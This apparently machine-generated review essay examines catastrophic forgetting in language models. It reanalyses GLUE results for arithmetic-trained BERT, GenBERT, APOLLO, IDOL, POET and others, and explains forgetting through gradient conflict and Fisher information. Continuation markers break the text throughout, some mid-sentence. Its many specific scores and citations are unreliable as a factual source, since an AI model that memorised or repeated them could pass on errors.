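On WNLI, BERT got 40 of 71 examples right (56.338%, which the paper truncates to 56.33) both before and after the arithmetic training. Seven of the simple models that Wang and colleagues tested when they introduced GLUE also scored 56.3% on this set, the score for always choosing the more common label. BERT had apparently never learned the task, so its unchanged score does not show that language understanding survives arithmetic training.

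The most common of MNLI's three labels covers 35.4% of the matched pairs, so the other two average 32.3%. BERT's scores of 32.73% on the matched pairs and 32.95% on the mismatched pairs are consistent with always giving one of the two less common labels. DistilBERT's 35.5% is consistent with always giving the most common one. On QNLI, BERT scored 50.53%, and the more common of the two labels covers 50.5% of the pairs.

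DistilBERT's 75.2 on MRPC is the most misleading score, because a model that calls every pair a paraphrase would get 74.8. Both figures are averages of accuracy and F1, the measure Sharma and colleagues used. DistilBERT's lead is equivalent to two or three pairs out of 408, so its MRPC result is about as bad as its zero on CoLA. BERT's 70.34% accuracy on MRPC is eight pairs better than calling every pair a paraphrase, which is also within the range of chance.

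Neither paper reports the models' individual answers, so all this is an inference from the total scores. Random guessing would produce similar scores on MNLI and QNLI. Whether the models always gave the same label or guessed makes no difference when judging what they still knew.

Some of BERT's scores are clearly better than a constant answer would get. It scored 70.49% on QQP, seven points above a constant answer, on a development set of about 40,000 pairs. Even its 0.08 on CoLA probably reflects a little real skill. The square of a Matthews correlation times the number of sentences gives a chi-squared value. Here that is 0.08² × 1,043, or about 6.7, which is above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. On SST-2 and STS-B, the model did far better than chance.

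### Did the models forget, or did fine-tuning fail?

If arithmetic training had erased everything BERT had learned about English, its scores should resemble those of a model that was never pre-trained. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) reports scores for such a model, a network of BERT's design that was given random parameters and then fine-tuned on seven GLUE tasks. The next table compares its scores with those of the arithmetic-trained BERT and of Wang and colleagues' network, which started with only ready-made word representations. All are development-set scores.

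| Task | BERT with random parameters | Network with ready-made word representations | BERT after arithmetic | Ordinary BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 61.0 | 66.7 | 32.7 | 83.9 |
| QNLI | 49.5 | 77.0 | 50.5 | 90.6 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 58.5 | 47.3 | 65.3 |
| MRPC, accuracy | 68.3 | 77.9 | 70.3 | 86.8 |
| QQP, accuracy | 63.2 | 85.3 | 70.5 | 90.6 |
| SST-2 | 80.5 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 91.6 |
| STS-B | 2.9 | 71.8 | 80 | 89 |

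On MNLI, BERT with random parameters scored 61.0% and the arithmetic-trained BERT 32.7%. Forgetting English cannot explain the difference, because the random model had no English to begin with and still learned a fair amount from MNLI's 392,702 training examples. A model needs very little understanding to do better than giving the same answer every time. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports 53.7% for a simple classifier that sees only the second sentence of each pair, and Wang and colleagues got 57.1% by averaging the representations of the words and ignoring their order. The arithmetic-trained BERT had access to all the information these methods use, but did not learn to use it during fine-tuning.

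The random-parameter results come from a different laboratory, but its fine-tuning was not unusually effective. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary pre-trained BERT on MNLI, it scored only 78.6%, about five points below Sharma and colleagues' result.

The STS-B results support the same conclusion. The arithmetic-trained BERT reached a correlation of 0.80 with human similarity ratings after fine-tuning on only 5,749 pairs, whereas the random BERT reached 0.03. It must have kept much of what pre-training taught it about words, and probably some knowledge beyond individual words, since it also beat the network that had ready-made word representations. A model that kept that much English should score at least 57% on MNLI. Most likely, it failed to train on MNLI, so its score there is almost no evidence of what it knew.

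QNLI, RTE and MRPC are less informative because the random BERT also scored at or very near what a constant answer would score on all three. Erased knowledge and failed training would therefore produce the same scores. On CoLA, which Kovaleva and colleagues did not test, the network with ready-made word representations scored 17.6 and the arithmetic-trained BERT scored 8, which is so low that either cause could explain it.

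The same network scored 87.5% on the SST-2 development set, which is a fairer comparison than the test set. After arithmetic training, DistilBERT matches that score and BERT beats it by only half a point. The small drop on SST-2 is therefore poor evidence that the two models kept their ability to understand sentences.

DistilBERT seems to have deteriorated more than BERT. It too apparently gave the same answer throughout MNLI, but its correlation on STS-B fell to 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between the two seeds. That is well above the random BERT and well below the 0.71 that Wang and colleagues reported for a plain average of word representations. Either DistilBERT had lost much of its knowledge of word meanings, or fine-tuning partly failed on STS-B as well.

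### What could make fine-tuning fail

The arithmetic-trained BERT's scores on MNLI, RTE and QNLI resemble those of the failed runs that Mosbach and colleagues traced to a fading training signal. In a failed run on RTE, the signal in the lower layers stayed weak throughout, while in a successful run it started weak but began to grow after about 70 updates.

Mosbach and colleagues also mapped the training error between the parameters of the pre-trained model, a failed model and a successful one. On RTE, MRPC and CoLA, the failed model was in a separate, shallow valley, with a ridge between it and the successful model. Small downhill steps cannot cross that ridge. Training BERT on arithmetic for 60 passes may leave it at a starting point from which the usual fine-tuning leads into the wrong valley.

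This is speculative, since they did not study models with arithmetic training. The failure would also have to persist for unusually long under the standard recipe of Devlin and colleagues, in which three passes through MNLI in batches of 32 come to nearly 37,000 updates. An unlucky seed is not a convincing explanation either, since DistilBERT's MNLI score varied by only about 0.1 points between its two seeds. The 2023 paper does not report how much the arithmetic-trained BERT's score varied between seeds.

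Constant answers can also come from the fine-tuning setup. In *Understanding BLOOM* (2022), BLOOM models labelled every CoLA sentence acceptable and every SST-2 sentence positive, and they never predicted "neutral" on MNLI. Changing how the training code padded short inputs to a common length helped. A general fault of this kind is unlikely in the arithmetic experiments, because the ordinary BERT and DistilBERT got normal scores. Still, a learning rate that suits an ordinary BERT may not suit one that has been trained for 60 passes on arithmetic, and neither paper gives its GLUE fine-tuning settings.

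A few checks that need little compute would help settle the matter. If fine-tuning failed, the training loss on MNLI should have stayed near 1.10, the value for a model that gives each of the three labels equal probability. Smaller learning rates and longer training might then raise the score, as they did for the larger BERT, and so might restoring the top layers to their pre-trained values before fine-tuning. If the score stayed at 33% after all these changes while a randomly initialised BERT in the same set-up reached 60%, the arithmetic training would have made the model harder to train than an untrained one, which would be an extreme loss of plasticity.

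The distinction matters when repairing such a model. A better fine-tuning recipe takes a few hours of computing, but if the knowledge is gone, the model needs more training on text. Until someone repairs it, the model is useless for MNLI either way, and Sharma and colleagues are right that a paper on arithmetic training should report more than arithmetic scores.

### Why GenBERT got off so lightly

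GenBERT shows that a BERT model can learn arithmetic and still understand English about as well as before. In the 2023 paper, Sharma and colleagues downloaded the finished GenBERT, trained with both the passages and the Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned it on GLUE with two seeds. It solved all of their held-out sums in the training range and scored 83.00 on MNLI, 90.83 on QNLI and 91.51 on SST-2, all within a point of ordinary BERT. On CoLA it scored 0.54 to BERT's 0.59, which may reflect a small but real loss. On RTE it scored 2.5 points higher than BERT, a difference of about seven sentence pairs.

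The same paper misdescribes how GenBERT retained its general language ability. It credits one million synthetic text examples, added to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Geva and colleagues actually used 2.5 million synthetic passages, and their purpose was to teach numerical reasoning in sentences. They prevented forgetting by also training the model to predict hidden words in real Wikipedia text. GenBERT's results support this, since the version trained on number problems and Wikipedia text, without the synthetic passages, scored 80.7 on SQuAD, only 0.4 points below BERT. Someone who followed the later account might generate a million synthetic passages and omit the Wikipedia training that prevented forgetting.

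The safeguard cannot fully explain why GenBERT kept far more of its language ability than the 2023 BERT, because GenBERT lost only three points on SQuAD even without it. The amount of training does not explain the difference either. Both the unprotected GenBERT and the 2023 BERT made 60 passes through their data, but GenBERT's data had one million problems and BERT's had 41,250, so GenBERT worked through about 24 times as many.

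The tests may explain part of the difference. To answer a SQuAD question, a model marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage. The number problems whose answer is one of the listed words also have their answer in the input, so training on them may have helped the model keep a related ability. Sharma and colleagues similarly warn that when models are trained on questions and answers, tests of the same form may not reveal what they have lost. GLUE classification relies on a single summary of the whole input, and training a model to fill in the results of sums does little to keep that summary useful. But SST-2 and STS-B also use the summary, and the arithmetic-trained BERT did reasonably well on both, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

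The training data also differed. GenBERT's million problems included dictionary words, dates and superlatives such as "oldest" and "highest", so the model could not solve them all if it ignored English. The 41,250 sums contained only numbers and signs, so a model trained on them for 60 passes could treat every input as a calculation.

GenBERT also learned to produce its answers one piece at a time, digit by digit for numbers, while BERT filled in the hidden result of each sum. Geva and colleagues shifted each problem to a random position, which spread GenBERT's calculations over the whole 512-token input. If the later training left its sums at the start of the input, it concentrated the changes on the positions that short GLUE sentences occupy.

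The experiments changed all of these things at once, so they cannot show which one mattered. Fine-tuning the unprotected GenBERT on MNLI would be a good first test. A score near 80 would mean something about the 2023 data or training procedure caused the collapse, and a score near 33 would mean GenBERT had collapsed too but SQuAD had not revealed it.

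## What happens to a model trained on logical text or programs?

Training on logical text or on programs has done far less harm to GLUE scores than training on bare sums. APOLLO, a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with words such as "therefore" and "although", averaged 89.3 on eight GLUE tasks, compared with 88.9 for ordinary RoBERTa. The clearest loss was 1.2 points on MNLI, in a model trained to work out the results of database queries. But most of these experiments cover only a few language tests, and many of those are inference tasks, which models practise directly in logic training.

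### How APOLLO learns from connecting words

In *APOLLO* (2022), Sanyal, Xu and colleagues tried to improve logical reasoning with ordinary sentences instead of invented examples. They searched Wikipedia and found 18.3 million sentences containing at least one word or phrase from two lists. The first list has 18 entries that mark a reason or a conclusion, such as "therefore", "hence" and "since". The second has eight that mark a contrast, such as "but", "although" and "however". The filter is crude. Sanyal and colleagues point out that the "still" in "I am still waiting for the call" has nothing to do with logic.

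The model then predicts hidden words in these sentences, as in BERT's pre-training, but the program hides only verbs, adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions and particles. In one example sentence, the Earth would cool if it froze over because it would be more reflective. Random masking might hide "would", which the model can restore from grammar alone. Selective masking might instead hide "more", where "less" would also be grammatical but would make no sense.

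In a second exercise, the model labels the same partly hidden sentence as "entailment" or "contradiction". The label comes from the connecting word, so "therefore" means entailment and "although" means contradiction. The program often hides the connecting word, so the model has to judge from the rest of the sentence. Training minimises the sum of the errors on the two exercises.

Sanyal and colleagues updated only the top two of RoBERTa's 24 layers because this gave the best reasoning scores of the layer counts they tried. They made three passes through the sentences in batches of 4,096, which comes to about 13,400 updates. They did not add ordinary masked-word training as a safeguard, arguing that their own version was already close to it.

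Two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, ReClor and LogiQA, were used to test reasoning. ReClor comes from graduate admission tests. In one of its questions, an economist argues that recovery from a recession requires investment, that investment requires public confidence, and that countries which put collective goals first therefore cannot recover quickly. The model has to find the missing assumption, which is that people in such countries lack confidence in economic policy. LogiQA comes from China's civil service exams. Questions in both sets have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

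APOLLO raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 35.3% to 42.1% on LogiQA and from 55.6% to 58.2% on ReClor. The ReClor gain is 26 questions out of 1,000, which could be chance. The LogiQA gain is 44 questions out of 651, which is less likely to be chance but is probably somewhat inflated. Sanyal and colleagues took the RoBERTa scores, which are averages of five runs, from *MERIt* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2022), and they do not state how many runs their APOLLO scores are based on. Another group reran RoBERTa on LogiQA and got scores between 36.6% and 37.1%, which would reduce the gain to about five points.

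The choice of text and the choice of hidden words both seem to matter. On LogiQA's development set, RoBERTa scored 35.0% after ordinary masked-word training on random Wikipedia sentences, 36.6% after the same training on the logical sentences, and 41.5% after selective masking of the logical sentences. Adding the entailment exercise raised the LogiQA score by just 0.1 points, to 41.6%, but raised the ReClor score by 1.8 points.

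### Does logic training improve general understanding?

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned APOLLO on every GLUE task except WNLI. They conclude that its reasoning training caused no catastrophic forgetting and that the new reasoning skills also benefit general language understanding. The table gives their development-set scores, ordered by the size of the change.

| Task | Development examples | RoBERTa | APOLLO | Change |
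|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 86.6 | 88.1 | +1.5 |
| MRPC | 408 | 90.9 | 92.2 | +1.3 |
| CoLA | 1,043 | 68.0 | 68.6 | +0.6 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 94.7 | 94.9 | +0.2 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 90.2 | 90.3 | +0.1 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 92.2 | 92.1 | −0.1 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 96.4 | 96.2 | −0.2 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 92.4 | 91.9 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 88.9 | 89.3 | +0.4 |

The data do not support the second conclusion. RTE and MRPC, the two smallest tasks, account for nearly all of the gain, and the other six changed by an average of 0.02 points. The gain on RTE amounts to four more sentence pairs classified correctly, and the gain on MRPC to five, if the MRPC scores are accuracies.

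Suppose each score comes from a single run, and APOLLO corrected those pairs without making any new mistakes. Even in this best case, neither gain could reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If the two models were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided under an exact version of McNemar's test would be 12.5% on RTE and 6.25% on MRPC.

The claim that APOLLO avoided catastrophic forgetting has better support. MNLI, QNLI and QQP have more than 55,000 development examples between them, and none of the three scores moved by more than 0.2 points. APOLLO's CoLA score rose slightly, whereas the arithmetic-trained BERT's fell from 59 to 8. A large loss would have shown up somewhere in this table, but a loss of about half a point might not have, because Sanyal and colleagues copied the RoBERTa scores from the 2019 paper that introduced the model and did not fine-tune RoBERTa themselves.

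The frozen layers also make the result hard to generalise. Sanyal and colleagues froze 22 of RoBERTa's 24 layers when they trained APOLLO, so we can't tell from its GLUE scores whether logical sentences are harmless or changing two layers is too little to do much damage. They also trained a version with all 24 layers unfrozen, which reasoned surprisingly well, and GLUE scores for that version would have been more informative.

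### When the skill and the test overlap

Three of the eight tasks in the table (MNLI, QNLI and RTE) are inference tasks. Training on logical text could raise the scores on these tasks and hide a loss on the others. Without these three tasks, APOLLO's average gain is 0.2 points, and that gain depends on the five pairs in MRPC.

APOLLO's entailment exercise shares two of its labels with MNLI, but they are less alike in meaning than in name. APOLLO labels a sentence such as "The chair is old but comfortable" a contradiction because it contains "but". In MNLI, a second sentence contradicts the first if it cannot be true when the first is.

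Some evidence suggests that practice at inference helps on the same tasks where APOLLO gained. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (2018), fine-tuning BERT on MNLI before the target task raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 79.1% on RTE and from 86.8% to 88.5% on MRPC. APOLLO may have improved for the same reason, or by chance, since scores on small tasks vary the most. Neither explanation requires an improvement in general understanding.

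The same experiments show that a model can get better at inference while getting worse at grammar. After training on QQP, the task of matching Quora questions, BERT's RTE score rose by four points, while its CoLA score fell from 55.2 to 49.7.

Researchers who study logical reasoning often treat natural language inference as part of their subject. *Towards LOGIGLUE* (Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2023) lists it as one of four standard formats for testing logic, and its benchmark includes ANLI, an adversarial dataset for the same task as MNLI. For a model trained on logic, CoLA, SST-2 and STS-B are therefore more independent tests of general language understanding than MNLI or RTE.

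### IDOL and the value of a control

In *IDOL*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa and other encoders to recognise the logical role of connecting words. They collected Wikipedia paragraphs containing five types of these words, which mark premises ("due to"), conclusions ("therefore"), negation ("no longer"), contrast ("however") and coordination ("in addition"). They replaced 70% of these words, and 0.6% of all other tokens, with a special marker. The model had to predict the type of each missing word, with the other tokens forming a sixth type, "logic unrelated".

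To prevent forgetting, the model also practised ordinary masked-word prediction. The combined training error was

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{type}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{MLM}}$$

with λ between about 0.7 and 0.9, so the safeguard had 10% to 30% of the weight. Training lasted 10,000 to 20,000 updates, and Xu and colleagues do not mention freezing any layers.

Their experiment has a control that APOLLO's GLUE test lacks, a copy of RoBERTa trained on the same paragraphs using only masked-word prediction. They also fine-tuned ordinary RoBERTa themselves. All scores below are averages over four seeds.

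| Test | RoBERTa | Masked words only | IDOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor, test accuracy | 55.2 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| LogiQA, test accuracy | 37.1 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| RACE, test accuracy | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| MNLI, matched | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 89.3 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| STS-B, Pearson | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| STS-B, Spearman | 92.5 | 92.1 | 92.2 |

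IDOL scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on two reading-comprehension tests, RACE and SQuAD 2.0. On the two GLUE tasks, it scored 0.2 points higher on MNLI and 0.3 lower on STS-B. Xu and colleagues reverse the GLUE results in their text, reporting a loss on MNLI and a gain on STS-B. Their broader conclusion holds either way because the differences are tiny.

Learning the types of connecting words probably did not cause the small drop on STS-B, because the control copy, which practised only masked-word prediction, dropped by 0.4 points. APOLLO lost 0.5 points on the same task. With 1,500 pairs and a correlation of about 0.92, the standard error of a single score is roughly 0.4 points, so all three drops could be due to chance. Alternatively, any further training on a narrow selection of Wikipedia might slightly weaken a model's ability to judge how similar two sentences are.

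The IDOL study is better designed, but it covers little of GLUE. Xu and colleagues classify MNLI as a test of sentence-level reasoning, so STS-B is their only GLUE task outside inference. They did not test CoLA.

The control also suggests that this kind of logic training is largely further practice in English. More than half of IDOL's gain on ReClor (3.2 of 5.4 points) came from masked-word prediction on the selected paragraphs. When Xu and colleagues removed the connecting words from the ReClor training questions before fine-tuning, IDOL's lead over RoBERTa on the development set shrank from 4.1 points to 1.4. Much of the advantage apparently comes from using words like "unless" and "therefore", which a model also needs for ordinary reading, so the training is unlikely to have done much harm.

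### MERIt and LogiGAN

For MERIt, which also uses Wikipedia, Jiao and colleagues linked the people, places and works mentioned in an article into a network, then looked for indirect connections. If one sentence connects a director to a film and another connects the film to an actor, the two support a third sentence that mentions both the director and the actor. The model learns to prefer that third sentence to false alternatives, which a program makes by putting the same two names into unrelated sentences.

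A model could find the right answer just by remembering who worked with whom, so Jiao and colleagues also replaced some names throughout an example with arbitrary ones. Even the correct answer is then false in the real world, and the model has to rely on the context.

They added ordinary masked-word prediction to avoid catastrophic forgetting, and trained RoBERTa for only 500 updates. Its average accuracy rose to 59.6% on ReClor and 38.9% on LogiQA. The only other test was DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, where accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.5%. DREAM also requires reasoning, so this gain is weak evidence about grammar or other basic language skills. Sanyal and colleagues object that training on altered names may distort the model's factual knowledge. GLUE could not settle this, since it does not test recall of facts.

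For *LogiGAN* (2022), Pi, Zhong and colleagues trained T5, a model that writes text, to fill in whole missing statements. If a passage said that Bob had decided to lose weight and continued with "therefore", T5 might have to write that he would go on a diet. A second model judged whether each proposed statement fitted the context, and its judgements were fed back into T5's training. The smaller T5 improved on all 12 datasets tested, which cover reasoning, reading comprehension and summarisation but do not include GLUE.

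The team trained another copy of T5 to fill in randomly chosen sentences, to test whether the model had just become better at writing sentences. Its average on seven of the datasets barely changed, from 49.8 to 50.1. Training T5 to fill in logical statements, without the second model, raised the average to 52.7. The team takes this as evidence that logical and linguistic ability are largely independent.

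That claim goes further than the experiment allows. The experiment shows that the choice of hidden sentences matters, but none of the 12 datasets measures grammar or sentence meaning separately from reasoning. A model could get better at logic and slightly worse at grammar and still produce these results. Fine-tuning the finished T5 on CoLA would have tested the claim more directly.

### Teaching GPT-2 to argue

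GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, so researchers can test it after the extra training without fine-tuning it first. Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, trained three sizes of GPT-2 on artificial arguments. They began with eight simple forms of valid argument and varied them to make 71. A program filled in the forms with subjects such as family relations, football clubs and cosmetics. For example, if every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James, and no classmate of James is a classmate of Theodore, then no workmate of Brad is a classmate of Theodore.

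The largest training set had 36,000 arguments and an equal number of extracts from news stories and old books, which Betz and colleagues added to stop the model from fitting the arguments too closely. The largest model, with 762 million parameters, completed the conclusions of new arguments almost perfectly when the topics and wording were familiar, and correctly about 70% to 90% of the time when they were unfamiliar.

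They then tested the models on GLUE's diagnostic set, the collection of hand-made inference examples. GPT-2 has no built-in way to choose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", so they turned each label into a phrase. For a girl who is eating a pizza and the statement that she is eating food, the phrases are "Therefore", "This rules out that" and "This neither entails nor rules out that". The method picks the phrase *p* that does most to make the statement *c* expected, which is the one with the lowest value of

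$$\frac{\text{PP}(c \mid p)}{\text{PP}(c)}$$

Perplexity (PP) measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the text's actual tokens.

Accuracy on the diagnostic set rose by 5 to 17 points, depending on the model's size, but perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text rose by a factor of 1.5. This means the average probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by a third, even though half of its new training data was ordinary prose.

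This is the clearest example of an inference score rising while a more general measure gets worse. Anyone who looked only at the diagnostic set would conclude that GPT-2's command of English had improved. Betz and colleagues suggest using a higher proportion of ordinary text in future training.

It is less clear what either change shows about GPT-2's abilities. The training arguments are full of phrases that introduce conclusions, such as "Therefore", so the model may have learned to respond to those phrases as much as to reason. The gains were also uneven. The two smaller models improved on SNLI, another inference dataset, but the largest got worse, and the training had no effect on LogiQA. As for the loss, a model just trained on news, old novels and syllogisms may be adapted to those styles and predict Wikipedia badly for a while without having forgotten any English. The team did not train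 a version on the news and books alone, which would have helped to separate these effects.

### POET and the results of programs

Training on connecting words and syllogisms still uses English text, but *Reasoning Like Program Executors* (Pi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains models on programs, a method it calls POET. The model receives a program and its input data and has to produce the program's output. The idea is that a program such as a calculator carries out a kind of reasoning, which a model can learn by imitating the program.

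In the version they tested most widely, the programs are queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. RoBERTa cannot generate answers, so it reads a query and a table laid out as a line of text, then marks the tokens in the table that the query would return. It trained on nearly two million examples and went through them about 13 times (50,000 updates on batches of 512), with no ordinary text mixed in as a safeguard.

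The training improved several kinds of reasoning about English text. RoBERTa gained 3.9 points on questions about financial reports that combine tables and prose, and 1.1 points on questions that require facts from more than one passage. Working out the programs' results seems essential. When Pi and colleagues instead trained BART, a model that can generate text, to restore missing parts of SQL queries, its reasoning scores hardly changed.

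They knew that such unusual training might cause catastrophic forgetting, so they compared ordinary RoBERTa with the SQL-trained version on three tests of language understanding. They fine-tuned both models themselves, with three seeds each.

| Test | RoBERTa | After SQL training |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| QuoRef, F1 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| MNLI, matched accuracy | 90.8 | 89.6 |

Pi and colleagues conclude that POET barely sacrifices language understanding, though they call the drop on MNLI noteworthy and suggest that adding language modelling might reduce it. The drop deserves more weight than they give it. It amounts to about 118 of 9,815 sentence pairs, which would be statistically insignificant under McNemar's test only if one model was right and the other wrong on more than 3,600 pairs. That is impossible when both models are right about 90% of the time.

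The scores on SQuAD and QuoRef are also less reassuring than they seem. Both tests require a model to find the answer in a passage, and Pi and colleagues had RoBERTa do this by marking tokens, which it had already been trained to do on SQL tables. The score fell on MNLI, the only test that requires a judgement about a whole pair of sentences. GenBERT's SQuAD score raised the same concern. Results on GLUE's grammar and sentiment tasks would have been useful.

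SQL training improved RoBERTa's reasoning about quantities, despite slightly lowering its performance on MNLI. Pi and colleagues fine-tuned models only on MNLI, then tested them on EQUATE, which covers whether statements involving numbers follow from one another. RoBERTa with SQL training averaged 67.5%, compared with 64.2% for RoBERTa without it, after fine-tuning on the same labelled data.

The MNLI result also shows how much a copied baseline can matter. Ordinary RoBERTa scored 90.8 in the POET experiments, 89.5 in Xu and colleagues' and 90.2 in the table that Sanyal and colleagues copied. The model and sentence pairs were the same, but the scores differ by more than POET's loss. That loss would halve to 0.6 points against the copied score and disappear against Xu and colleagues'. APOLLO's gain of 0.1 points on MNLI could likewise have been a small loss if Sanyal and colleagues had fine-tuned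 RoBERTa themselves and obtained 90.8.

A loss of 1.2 points is still far smaller than the 51 points that the arithmetic-trained BERT lost on the same task. POET shows that a model can train for a long time on material other than English prose, with no safeguard, and keep nearly all of its MNLI score.

Training on bare arithmetic did not always ruin a model's reading. Pi and colleagues trained BART on calculations such as 152.0 + 99.0 − 70.3, with no words. After fine-tuning, it gave exactly the right answer to 67.4% of the questions in DROP, a reading test that requires calculation, compared with 66.2% for ordinary BART. When the training instead gave the numbers as named variables, mixed with 30 irrelevant ones, the score rose to 75.2%. Better arithmetic could hide some loss of English on this test, and Pi and colleagues did not run MNLI on either model. But a BART that had collapsed as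 badly as the arithmetic-trained BERT could hardly have answered two-thirds of the questions about English passages.

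## Why does some training erase language ability and some not?

Training on bare sums made BERT useless for MNLI. But RoBERTa kept almost all of its MNLI score after training on nearly two million database queries, and BART could still answer questions about English passages after training on sums. Controlled studies of continued training suggest that forgetting depends mainly on how much the new data differs from the old and on how large the training steps are. The evidence on the effect of model size is conflicting. A model can also retain knowledge but fail to use it, and none of the arithmetic studies tested whether this happened to BERT.

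### How a step can help one task and hurt another

A model uses one set of parameters for everything it does. Its error on a body of data, called the loss, depends on all of them. The gradient of the loss has one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At each step, training computes the gradient on the new data and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the distance. To a first approximation, the loss on the old data then changes by

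$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding the results. If the total is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions, and a step that improves arithmetic makes the model worse at English.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, its gradient on English text is (2, 1), and the learning rate is 0.01. The table shows one training step on each of three kinds of new data.

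| Gradient on new data | Dot product with (2, 1) | Change in new loss | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 7 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| (−3, 1) | −5 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

In the last row, lowering the first parameter reduces the English loss but increases the loss on the new data. The same change to the second parameter reduces both losses, but the opposing effects of the first parameter outweigh this.

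The formula is less useful at the start of continued pre-training. A well-trained model sits near a low point of its old loss, where the old gradient is almost zero, so the formula predicts almost no change. The change there depends mainly on curvature, or how steeply the loss climbs as a parameter moves away from that point. For example, if the old loss rises by ½(100*a*² + *b*²) when two parameters move by *a* and *b*, moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.005.

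Experiments support the link between opposing gradients and forgetting. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), researchers trained large language models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. Among the old questions whose gradients opposed those of the new ones, the third with the strongest opposition accounted for most of the forgetting. In a simpler experiment, *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) gradually changed a second task from a copy of the first into its reverse. Forgetting increased as the gradients became more opposed; a task halfway between the two caused much less forgetting than the full reversal.

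Gradient conflict is only a local measure, since the gradients change as the parameters move. The actual step also differs from the current gradient, because common training algorithms combine that gradient with earlier ones and rescale it for each parameter. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) therefore compares the old gradients with the actual step.

### Fisher information and the 800 parameters

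Sharma and colleagues used Fisher information to explain why arithmetic training hurt some GLUE tasks more than others. For a parameter θᵢ, it is

$$I(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log f(y;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *f* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *y*, and the average runs over the examples. A high value means that a small change in the parameter has a large effect on the model's predictions. If the model's probabilities match the data, Fisher information also equals the curvature of the loss, which gives a rough estimate of forgetting:

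$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i I_{\text{old}}(\theta_i)\,(\Delta\theta_i)^2$$

A parameter does damage if it matters for the old data and has moved a long way. The estimate ignores interactions between parameters.

In their 2023 paper, Sharma and colleagues trained separate copies of BERT on arithmetic, CoLA, MRPC and RTE. They selected the 800 parameters with the highest Fisher information for arithmetic in each of BERT's 12 layers, then measured how much the three GLUE tasks depended on those parameters. They report that this dependence varied between tasks, in line with the drop in each task's score. CoLA shared more parameters with arithmetic in the early layers than in the later ones. In their 2022 study of DistilBERT, they also found that the parameters most important for arithmetic mattered more to CoLA than to MRPC.

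Overlap of this kind is a plausible cause of forgetting, but these results are weak evidence for it. The 9,600 selected parameters are fewer than one in 10,000 of BERT's 110 million. Some parameters may matter for every task, and Sharma and colleagues did not compare this overlap with the overlap between two language tasks. Three tasks would also fall into the expected order by chance one time in six.

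The pattern Sharma and colleagues wanted to explain is doubtful too, because performance on MRPC collapsed along with performance on CoLA, and BERT had apparently never learned WNLI. They also state that WNLI depends least on the shared parameters, but they list Fisher scores only for arithmetic, CoLA, MRPC and RTE.

The overlap is a correlation, and it doesn't account for how much the parameters changed. A parameter that is vital for arithmetic may have hardly changed during the arithmetic training. A direct test would be to restore the 9,600 parameters to their original values and see whether the CoLA score recovers, then do the same with 9,600 randomly chosen ones. The success of elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the parameters that matter most for ordinary text, is better evidence because that method changes the training itself.

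### How far the new data is from ordinary text

The clearest measurement of the effect of data distance comes from *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). The researchers pre-trained a 405-million-parameter model on the Pile, a large and mostly English collection, then continued training on either a newer English collection with many of the same sources or German web pages. The table shows the loss on held-out Pile text, along with the loss of a model trained only on the new collection.

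| New data | Before | After | Model trained only on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 300 billion tokens | 2.17 | 2.44 | 2.51 |
| German, 200 billion tokens | 2.17 | 3.56 | 3.97 |

The loss rose about five times as much after German as after English. A rise of 1.39 means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell to a quarter of what it was.

In both cases, however, the model's advantage in loss over a model that had never trained on the Pile shrank by a little under four-fifths. German did more damage largely because a model that knows only German is much worse at English.

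Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, found a general rule that fits this. During continued pre-training, the loss on old data moves from the curve it would have followed without the change of data towards the curve of a model trained only on the new data. The extra loss is

$$\Delta L = B\left(1 - (1 + E \cdot S)^{-\beta}\right)$$

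where *S* is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps so far, and *B*, *E* and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The extra loss rises quickly at first and then levels off towards *B*. When Wang and colleagues used legal texts, which were further from the original web text than their other collection, the loss rose more sharply.

If the rule also holds for encoders, a model eventually keeps only the abilities that the new data requires. Wikipedia sentences containing "therefore" use most of English, so training on them put little of APOLLO's and IDOL's language ability at risk. A model trained only on bare sums would end up with no English, and BERT was moving towards that point.

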